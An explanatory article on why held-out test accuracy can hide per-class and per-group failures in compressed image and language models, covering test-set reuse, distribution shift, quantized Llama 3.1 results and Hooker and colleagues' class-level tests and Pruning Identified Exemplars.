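# How held-out accuracy can hide failures in compressed and other trained models

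## Test sets, averages and compressed models

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers that a machine-learning model gives on examples kept out of its training. Researchers use it to rank models, and companies use it to decide whether a model is good enough to release. Both also use it to judge compression, which makes a smaller copy of a model that needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. If the copy scores within a point or so of the original, people usually conclude that compression did almost no harm. But Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) argued in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that a compressed image classifier can keep its average score and still get much worse at particular classes and images. Other researchers have made the same criticism of relying on held-out accuracy for uncompressed models.

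### Training sets, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

Suppose a developer has 100,000 photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. Most of them go into the training set, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on these photographs are mostly right. The developer uses another portion, the validation set, to choose between variants of the model, such as a larger and a smaller network. The rest are the test set, which the developer does not use until both steps are finished.

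A large enough network can memorise its training examples and their labels, so a high score on them is weak evidence about new photographs. The validation score also slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the best score among twenty variants is partly due to luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the test set's role as a hope that it will serve as a fresh sample.

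When is that hope justified? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out sufficient conditions. They work with average error, but accuracy has the same form. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$,

$$\hat{A}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. What the developer wants to know is a different quantity, the probability that $f$ answers a new example correctly. The score is a sound estimate of it if the test examples are independent of the model (nobody trained on them, for instance), if there are enough of them, and if they are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. With 10,000 such examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the typical sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points.

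The i.i.d. assumption means that each example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Fifty frames from one video are not independent, and are closer to one example than to fifty. When the assumption holds, the test score estimates the model's average accuracy over the whole distribution. It does not guarantee similar accuracy on rare kinds of examples or on data from a different distribution.

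For classifiers that choose among many classes, the usual form of the measure is top-1 accuracy. The model gives every class a score, and its answer counts as correct only if the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and gives credit if the label is anywhere among the five highest. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the uncompressed network that Hooker and colleagues trained reached 76.68% top-1 and 93.25% top-5. (An uncompressed original of this kind is known as the dense model.)

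### Why one number became the measure

Single test scores gained much of their authority because of a funding problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much early work in artificial intelligence, and researchers repeatedly promised more than they delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which replaced grand aims with concrete problems, made the training data public, and scored every group's system on data the group had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) relays linguists' accounts that Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek at IBM were mainly responsible for the change, and that the early subjects were speech recognition and machine translation.

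A single score per system lets a funder rank rival groups without assessing their theories or promises. The practice then spread well beyond DARPA. Beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark is now what Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase, call the "iron rule" of machine learning. Compression researchers adopted the same measure, and they typically report top-1 accuracy against the fraction of the model removed.

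### What the average weighs

Divide a test set into groups that do not overlap, by class, language, age or anything else. Let $p_g$ be the share of the test set in group $g$, and $A_g$ the model's accuracy on that group. Overall accuracy is then

$$A=\sum_g p_g A_g .$$

If a group makes up 2% of the test set, and the dense model gets 80% of it right while the compressed copy gets 40%, the group's errors lower the average by $0.02\times(80-40)=0.8$ points. If accuracy on everyone else stays at 95%, the overall score goes from 94.7% to 93.9%. Most people would accept that drop in exchange for a much smaller model, although the copy now gets examples from that group wrong three times as often. A gain of about 0.82 points on the other 98% would leave the average unchanged.

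This sum weights each group by its frequency in the test set, regardless of how serious the mistakes are. That is reasonable if all errors are equally serious and the test set resembles the data people will use the model on. Otherwise, a good score can mislead in two ways, which need different remedies.

In an aggregation failure, the test set contains the failing examples, but the average hides them. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained networks to identify blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Before any compression, the networks had an overall error of 5.30%, but they missed 62.65% of the blond men and 19.09% of the blond women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set.

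Breaking down the error by sex alone would have been misleading. Error was lower on men (2.37%) than on women (7.15%) because so few of the men are blond that "not blond" is nearly always the right answer for a man. The evidence of the failure was available, but it shows up only when someone splits the photographs by both sex and hair colour, which requires labels for both.

In a coverage failure, the failing inputs are absent or nearly absent from the test set, so no summary of the results can reveal them. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) covers 120 compressed configurations of small language models and finds that storing weights in 8 bits reduces accuracy by less than 0.5%. All of its benchmarks are in English, so if one of the compressed models had become useless in Swahili, the results would be the same, and no breakdown of them would show the failure.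 The paper lists the English-only tests among its limitations, along with possible effects on underrepresented inputs, which it did not measure.

Coverage failures often come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it is used on. A classifier that scores well on clear photographs may do badly on foggy ones. Researchers have imitated such shifts by adding blur, noise and artificial fog to the ImageNet test images, and a model can score much lower on the altered images than on the originals.

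Held-out accuracy can hide failures even without a distribution shift. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is of some dangerous kind. An i.i.d. test set of 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such inputs, so the test will most likely miss the problem even if the model fails on every one of them.

Whether a failure is one of coverage or aggregation depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding 500 Swahili questions to a benchmark of 10,000 English questions turns a coverage failure into an aggregation failure. The results now include evidence of the model's failures in Swahili, but the average will hide most of it until someone reports the Swahili score separately.

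### How compression changes a model

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. Large language models have billions of weights, and compression reduces either the number of weights or the space each one takes.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole parts of the network. The fraction of weights set to zero is the sparsity. The most common rule is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero; the reasoning, as *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024) explains it, is that these contribute least to the final prediction. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 in place of 16 or 32. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so every weight has to move to the nearest one available. *Perplexity Can Miss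 SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) gives a standard formula for this rounding. For $b$ bits,

$$\hat{w}=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}.$$

Here $s$ is the step between neighbouring values. The table below applies both methods to eight made-up weights. The largest is 0.70, so the 4-bit step is 0.70/7 = 0.10 and the 8-bit step is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055.

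| Original weight | After 50% magnitude pruning | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.419 | −0.40 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.309 | 0.30 |
| −0.09 | 0 | −0.088 | −0.10 |
| −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.661 | −0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.20 |

Magnitude pruning selects weights by their size, regardless of the signals they will multiply. If an input sends a signal of 5 to the last weight and nothing to the others, the original sum is 0.90. The sum becomes zero after pruning, 1.00 after rounding to 4 bits, and 0.91 after rounding to 8 bits. An input that sends a signal only to the first weight gives the same sum in the original and all three compressed copies. The same compression can therefore be harmless for one input and drastic for another, and its effect on average accuracy depends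 on how often each kind of input occurs.

One weakness of rounding is that the largest weight sets the step for all the others. If the largest weight were 1.40 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit step would double to 0.20 and the weight of −0.09 would round to zero. Practical schemes therefore compute a separate step for each row or small block of weights.

Developers also give the network a chance to adjust to compression. Hooker and colleagues pruned weights gradually during training, while the remaining weights could still change. Developers can quantize a network after training, which takes little compute, or simulate the rounding from the start of training so that the network learns weights that tolerate it (quantization-aware training). A third method, distillation, trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher".

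### From changed weights to changed answers

Compression slightly changes nearly every score inside a model, but most answers stay the same because the changes are too small to overcome the margin, the gap between the model's scores for its top two answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measures the margin as a difference of log-probabilities. If a dense model gives "rock crab" a probability of 50% and "fiddler crab" 40%, the margin is $\ln(50/40)\approx 0.22$. If it gives its top answer 98% and the runner-up 1%, the margin is about 4.6. If compression then moves the gap by 0.3 towards the runner-up in both cases, the first answer changes to "fiddler crab" and the second stays the same. Mild compression therefore changes answers mainly where the dense model's top two answers were already close in probability.

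### The copy that people run

People compress language models mainly to save memory. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of a model with 7 billion weights at about 13 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, 7 with 8-bit weights and 4 with 4-bit weights. Only the 4-bit version is feasible on a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory. Weights with fewer bits also move faster between memory and processor, which matters as much on a cheap server as on a laptop. Pruning saves space and time less reliably, because the weights it sets to zero still take up both unless the storage format and the hardware can skip them.

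Phone makers compress some models heavily. Apple (2025), for example, described an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters trained to work with 2-bit weights. Apple again used quantization-aware training for its third generation of models, which includes both server and on-device models.

People may run a different version of an openly released model from the one that earned its reputation. Google launched Gemma 3 with 16-bit weights, and Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, describe how it established itself in that form, running on a single high-end data-centre chip. A month later Google released quantized versions for consumer graphics cards, which cut the largest model from 54 gigabytes to 14.1, according to The Decoder. The gap was about two months for the next generation, when *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced 4-bit copies and a mobile format that reduces one of the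 smaller models to 1 gigabyte. Google also publishes unquantized weights for users to convert themselves, and the resulting copies may never be evaluated on a test set.

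## The case for relying on held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy comes with a mathematical guarantee, which few other ways of judging a model can offer. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to fall from its true value. For a model $f$ with true accuracy $A(f)$ and measured accuracy $\hat{A}(f)$ on $n$ test examples,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{A}(f)-A(f)|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

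Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

Researchers usually report ImageNet accuracy on a set of 50,000 images, for which $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0061. The measured accuracy is therefore within about 0.6 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

The formula holds for a network of any size, pruned or not, and using it doesn't require understanding how the network works. The margin depends only on the number of test examples, and is 1.4 points with 10,000 examples and 6.1 points with 500. The same inequality applies to the difference in accuracy between a dense model and its compressed copy. When both models are tested on the same 50,000 images, it puts the measured difference within 1.2 points of the true one. These are worst-case figures, and the real errors are usually smaller.

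The guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the test set, and only models chosen without using the test set. In practice people break both conditions, so the defence of held-out accuracy also needs evidence that it remains reliable when they do.

### Reusing the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning hyperparameters on the test set as common practice. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Choosing a model by its test score can make it look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will probably score about 55%, and a developer who picks it will think it has learned something. Keeping the test set secret does not solve this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026)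 points out that the model and the test set stop being independent once test scores guide the choice of model, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly.

By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost a decade on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both. They drew photographs from the original sources, Flickr for ImageNet and a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, and followed the original labeling instructions. They tested classifiers published over a decade on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

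Every classifier's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and sampling error on a set of that size is at most about one point.

The rankings, however, barely moved. The top ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th. New accuracy followed old accuracy along a straight line:

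$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}\approx 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%.$$

The slope of new-test accuracy against old-test accuracy is evidence against overfitting. If researchers had mainly been adapting their models to quirks of the old test images, the later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They gained more, about 1.1 points on the new images for each point on the old ImageNet set and 1.7 for each point on the old CIFAR-10 set.

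Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had asked crowd workers which candidate photographs showed a given class, and they assembled three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set with the lowest selection rate, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the highest. All the labels were correct. This result supports using held-out accuracy to rank models, but it undermines treating 82.9% as a model's accuracy on photographs in general. They also could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same number of points.

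Competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post prediction problems, allow a cleaner test because no one has to rebuild anything. Kaggle randomly splits each test set in two. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, and their score on the private part decides the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, 34 of which used plain accuracy. One of them attracted 35,247 submissions.

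In all but one of the 34 competitions, private accuracy closely tracked public accuracy. The exception had a split that was not i.i.d. The other competitions with large average gaps had very small test sets (one had 90 public examples) or, in one case, about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions in the most popular competitions, the gap reached about one point. A stricter statistical test showed more discrepancies than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but not enough to change which models looked good. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will reuse.

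Part of the explanation is that trying many models costs less precision than one might expect. If a developer fixes $k$ models in advance, the margin that covers all of them at once is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which for a million models and 50,000 images is still only 1.3 points. Researchers do not fix their models in advance, but in effect they may be choosing from a limited stock. Networks trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* notes, which leaves less room to exploit the luck of a particular test set. Arora and Zhang, in work that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises, proposed measuring the stock by how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. A description of 100 bits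 can pick out at most $2^{100}$ models, and putting that number in the formula gives a margin of 2.7 points.

None of this helps if a model has trained on the test answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models trained on the public test sets of HELM, a suite of language-model benchmarks, scored well but had no meaningful ability to generalise. Kaggle hides its labels, but *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, still found some overfitting to the public scores and relies on the private ones instead. Reusing a test set may also become riskier as people rank models on several criteria at once. An organiser with a single ranking can limit leakage by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the record. If cost, safety and skill can be weighted in many ways, far more submissions can set a record, and each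 record gives developers more feedback about the hidden test set.

### Accuracy on the line

The guarantee's other condition, that the distribution stays the same, rarely holds exactly once people use a model. Here the defenders rely on an observed pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, on one distribution. They tested each model on held-out data from that distribution and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, one point per model.

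Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relation between two accuracies has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues straightened it by converting each accuracy to the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts for as much as going from 50% to 84%. On this scale the models fell close to a line,

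$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}})\approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}})+v.$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
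| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially useful to the case for relying on held-out accuracy, because the shifted score is accuracy in whichever region of the world the model handled worst, and ordinary test accuracy still predicted it almost perfectly.

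Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model that would produce one. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$A=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

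so its probit is a linear function of $s$. A second test set with a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives another linear function of the same $s$, and the two accuracies must lie on a line. The model assumes that a single number describes how good a classifier is. Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy but different strengths could lie well off the line. Miller and colleagues also trained their models independently of one another, so their results do not settle whether a compressed copy stays on the line of the model it came from.

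### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported some exceptions themselves. When they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ fell to 0.44. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to detect breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. For a yes-or-no task, 50% is guessing. (When equally accurate models behave differently on other data, researchers speak of underspecification.)

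On the same tissue images, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, beyond a certain point, versions of a network that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. They made these versions by retraining the last layer of each of ten networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the training data, and trained some with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The downward trend was obvious among the deliberately varied versions but faint among the ordinarily trained ones, which differed little in test accuracy. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary versions trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, which is roughly how an earlier study had missed it.

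Inverse patterns, in which models with higher test accuracy do worse on new data, also appeared on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. The usual cause is a feature that helps on one distribution and misleads on the other. If cows stand on grass in the training and test photographs but on sand in the new ones, a model that relies on the background will score higher on the test set and make more mistakes on the new photographs. Choosing the model with the best test score will then miss the one that works best on the new photographs.

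Mislabeled training data can have the same effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then corrupted some of the labels. They trained networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell. The same reversal appeared among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images.

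Their explanation is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image. Using those details does little harm on similar data, but when they all change together, their small effects add up. Collecting more data does not help if the proportion of wrong labels stays the same, because the network then has more of them to memorise. These conditions were harsh, though. The satellite experiment corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, and the correlation was positive again for networks that did not memorise the whole training set.

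A more basic objection is that the benchmarks themselves may be too easy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out when a distribution shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general. It shows that under those conditions, test accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data should not have a strong positive correlation. On most popular benchmarks the two are strongly positively correlated, so those benchmarks are poor tests for this reliance.

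Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many images in one medical dataset showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could easily pass a test at a second hospital where most of the patients also had tubes, but it would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most. Miller and colleagues' correlations remain correct for the data they measured, but they are weak evidence about a model that has learned a shortcut that also works on those data.

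Averaging can also produce the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether chest X-rays showed any abnormality and tested them on images from a hospital system the models had not seen. The correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Models with higher familiar accuracy tended to do worse on the subset, but they did so much better on the other 16,433 images that their overall accuracy was still higher. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, were more common in the subset.

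An algorithm found that subset by searching for images on which better models do worse, so the result warrants some caution. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked it on models that were not used in the search, and found that random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. They did not check the result on new images. The size of the effect also varies a great deal. In a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest such subset was 6% of the data. The preprint's abstract called the line "often an artifact" of aggregation, which the conference version softened to "can be".

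### Nearly lossless compression

Defenders of held-out accuracy can cite direct measurements on compressed language models. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) quantized all three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 from their original 16-bit format, BF16, and ran more than 500,000 evaluations. Two of the three formats they tried stored both weights and activations (the signals that pass between layers) in 8 bits, one as floating-point numbers and the other as integers. The third reduced only the weights, to 4 bits. The table shows average scores on two collections of benchmarks. The first covers school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and the second is harder.

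| Collection | Model size (billions of weights) | 16-bit original | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 74.06 | 73.55 | 74.29 | 73.11 |
| First | 70 | 84.40 | 84.16 | 84.29 | 84.00 |
| First | 405 | 86.79 | 86.89 | 86.20 | 86.78 |
| Second | 8 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| Second | 70 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Second | 405 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

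The largest model lost 0.01 points on the first collection when its weights went from 16 bits to 4. Several compressed copies scored higher than their originals, presumably by luck. Kurtić and colleagues adjusted their quantization settings on the first collection and used the second as a check, so they followed the rule against tuning on the test. Results on practical tasks were similar. The 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights solved 80.5% of the programming problems in one benchmark, compared with 79.7% for the original. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* also reports small losses, below 0.5% for 8-bit weights.

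These results depend on choosing the quantization settings carefully. An earlier study had reported that the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points lower on the harder collection with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating point. Kurtić and colleagues cut that loss to 0.7 points with better settings, but people who convert a model at home may not take the same care. The results also depend on which tests go into the average. Two methods of 4-bit quantization, GPTQ and AWQ, came within 0.4 points of each other on the academic benchmarks, but on open-ended tasks the smallest model did 2.9 points better with GPTQ.

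Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages did. With 8-bit integers, the largest model fell from 38.9 to 35.8 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Kurtić and colleagues leave out tasks where the original model scored below 40 when they report the worst loss on any one task, so their figure excludes this drop. They set the cutoff because low scores are noisy, and on the same problems the 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points with 8-bit floating point. The table of averages does not show changes this large in either direction, or how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

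### Accuracy within groups

In their best reply to examples like the blond men in CelebA, defenders of held-out accuracy argue that the fault lies in averaging, not in held-out testing. The error rate on blond men is itself a held-out measurement, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, with the number of blond men in the test set in place of $n$. On this view, developers don't need a new theory of evaluation, but they should report accuracy for every group they care about instead of relying on the overall average.

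That addresses aggregation failures well, but it can require a lot of data and work. ImageNet's 50,000 test images include only 50 of each class, so the inequality gives a margin of 19 points per class. A developer needs about 4,600 examples of every group to reduce the margin to 2 points. Someone also has to think of the groups and label them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found their subsets without such labels, but they needed hundreds or thousands of models to do it.

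The reply does not address coverage failures, and good results on the groups in the test set may not carry over to new conditions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested this for shifts in which the link between a record's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, accuracy on the worst group in familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on the worst group after the shift. Five runs are few, but the chest tubes show how this can happen. A developer can catch the shortcut by separately scoring collapsed lungs without a tube, if the test set contains enough of them. But if every collapsed lung in the test set has a tube, the model can score well in every group anyone can define.

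## The case that compression hides its losses in the average

A model's average score can stay about the same after compression because its answers barely changed, or because gains on some inputs offset losses on others. The benchmark averages for the quantized Llama models fit either explanation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues compared dense and compressed image classifiers class by class and then image by image to find out which explanation holds. They concluded that compressed networks maintain overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on a small number of classes.

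### Thirty networks for every setting

Two networks with the same design and training data still disagree on some images because they start from different random weights. A difference between one dense network and one pruned network could therefore come from either the random start or the pruning. To separate the two, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for every setting, each from its own random start, and compared the populations of dense and pruned networks.

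They did this on CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, with sparsities of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They tuned the pruning schedule for each dataset to keep top-1 accuracy as high as possible, so careless pruning is unlikely to explain the results. On ImageNet they also tried three kinds of quantization on networks already trained with 32-bit weights. One stores the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the other two store them as 8-bit integers.

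### A test for every class

If compression did the same harm everywhere, every class would lose as many percentage points as the overall score. Hooker and colleagues took this as their null hypothesis and tested it separately for each class. Write $\beta_0^c$ for the dense networks' accuracy on class $c$ and $\beta_0^M$ for their overall accuracy, and use the subscript $t$ for networks compressed to level $t$. The null hypothesis is then

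$$\beta_0^c-\beta_0^M=\beta_t^c-\beta_t^M .$$

Suppose the dense networks average 80% on some class and the networks at 90% sparsity average 70%, a drop of 10 points. Overall accuracy falls by only 4.08 points, from 76.68% to 72.60%, so this class has lost 5.92 points more than the average class.

Whether 5.92 points is more than luck depends on how much the networks differ among themselves. Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, divides the difference by an estimate of its random error:

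$$t=\frac{\bar d_t-\bar d_0}{\sqrt{s_t^2/30+s_0^2/30}} .$$

Here $\bar d$ is the gap between class accuracy and overall accuracy, averaged over the 30 networks, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that gap. If both standard deviations are 3 points, the class in the example has a $t$ of about −7.6. When the null hypothesis is true, values beyond about ±2 occur in 5% of tests. Hooker and colleagues count any class beyond that threshold as significantly affected.

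The table shows the ImageNet results. Its last column counts Pruning Identified Exemplars (PIEs), the paper's term for images on which the two populations disagree.

| Networks | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparse | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparse | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparse | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
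| 90% sparse | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integer, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integer, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

(The class counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text of one version has somewhat different ones, such as 582 instead of 637 at 90% sparsity.)

### How many classes would shift by chance

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so testing 1,000 classes would produce about 50 significant results even if compression affected every class equally. The paper does not compare its counts with this figure. Most of the 58 affected classes in the 16-bit networks and the 68 in the networks at 30% sparsity are probably false alarms, but chance cannot plausibly account for the counts of 170, 372 and 637, or for the 119 and 144 in the 8-bit networks.

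The evidence is therefore weakest where pruning best preserves the average. At 30% sparsity, top-1 accuracy falls by 0.22 points and there is little sign of uneven damage. At 90% sparsity, the uneven damage is obvious, but average accuracy also falls by four points, which would already deter many developers. The claim that the average hides losses is best supported by 50% sparsity, which lowers accuracy by 0.81 points and shifts 170 classes, and by fixed-point 8-bit quantization, which lowers it by only 0.22 points and shifts 119.

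The fixed-point 8-bit networks and the 30% sparse networks have the same top-1 accuracy, 76.46%, but quantization shifts 119 classes and pruning shifts 68. A developer who looked only at top-1 accuracy would miss this difference. The comparison also qualifies the paper's conclusion that quantization does far less uneven harm than pruning. Hooker and colleagues compared quantization with 50% pruning, but it looks worse when compared with 30% pruning.

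On CIFAR-10, the class-level test found few affected classes. The four sparsities gave one, one, zero and two, while testing ten classes at the 5% level produces 0.5 false positives on average. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even a heavily pruned network has enough weights left to handle ten classes of small pictures. Other work, however, suggests that the ImageNet result extends to other networks. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports that imbalances between classes appeared or grew across more than 100,000 pruned image classifiers.

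### What an affected class has lost

Some of the 637 affected classes at 90% sparsity did better than the average, and others did worse. A class that lost only one point while the overall score lost four counts as a relative gain. ImageNet's test set has 50 images of every class, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the class accuracies. Relative gains and losses over all 1,000 classes therefore have to cancel out, but the number of classes on each side can differ. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2020) describe pruning as "selective brain damage" in *What Does a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?*, a shorter workshop version of the study. They report that more of the affected classes gained in relative terms than lost, but that the losses were larger.

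A statistically significant loss can also be small. With 30 networks in each group and standard deviations of 3 points, a relative change of about 1.6 points is enough to pass the threshold. In a class with 50 test images, that is less than one image. Some classes lost far more, but the count of 637 doesn't show how many were badly damaged.

The null hypothesis is also strict, because it requires every class to lose the same number of points, and a class with 97% accuracy has less room to fall than one with 50%. Suppose pruning reduced skill equally on every class, measured on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for distribution shifts. If one class fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, a class at 97% would fall to 96%, and a class at 50% would fall to 45%. The last two losses differ from the average, and with 30 networks the test could easily flag both classes. So part of the unevenness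 at high sparsity may come from differences in the classes' starting accuracy. Even then, a developer whose product depends on the class that started at 50% has lost more accuracy than the average suggests.

Finally, the test accounts for variation among networks but not among photographs. All the networks are tested on the same 50 images of a class, so if ten are ambiguous, the class may look fragile even though compression would not affect most pictures of the same object. It therefore helps to know which images the networks classify differently after compression.

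### Images whose most common answer changes

For each image, Hooker and colleagues took the answer that the largest number of dense networks gave and the answer that the largest number of compressed networks gave. They call this most common answer the modal label, written $y^M$. The image $i$ is a PIE at compression level $t$ if the two modal labels differ:

$$\text{PIE}_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y^M_{i,0}\neq y^M_{i,t}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

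If 20 of the 30 dense networks classify an image as "espresso" and 18 of the 30 pruned networks classify it as "red wine", the image is a PIE. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabeled photographs.

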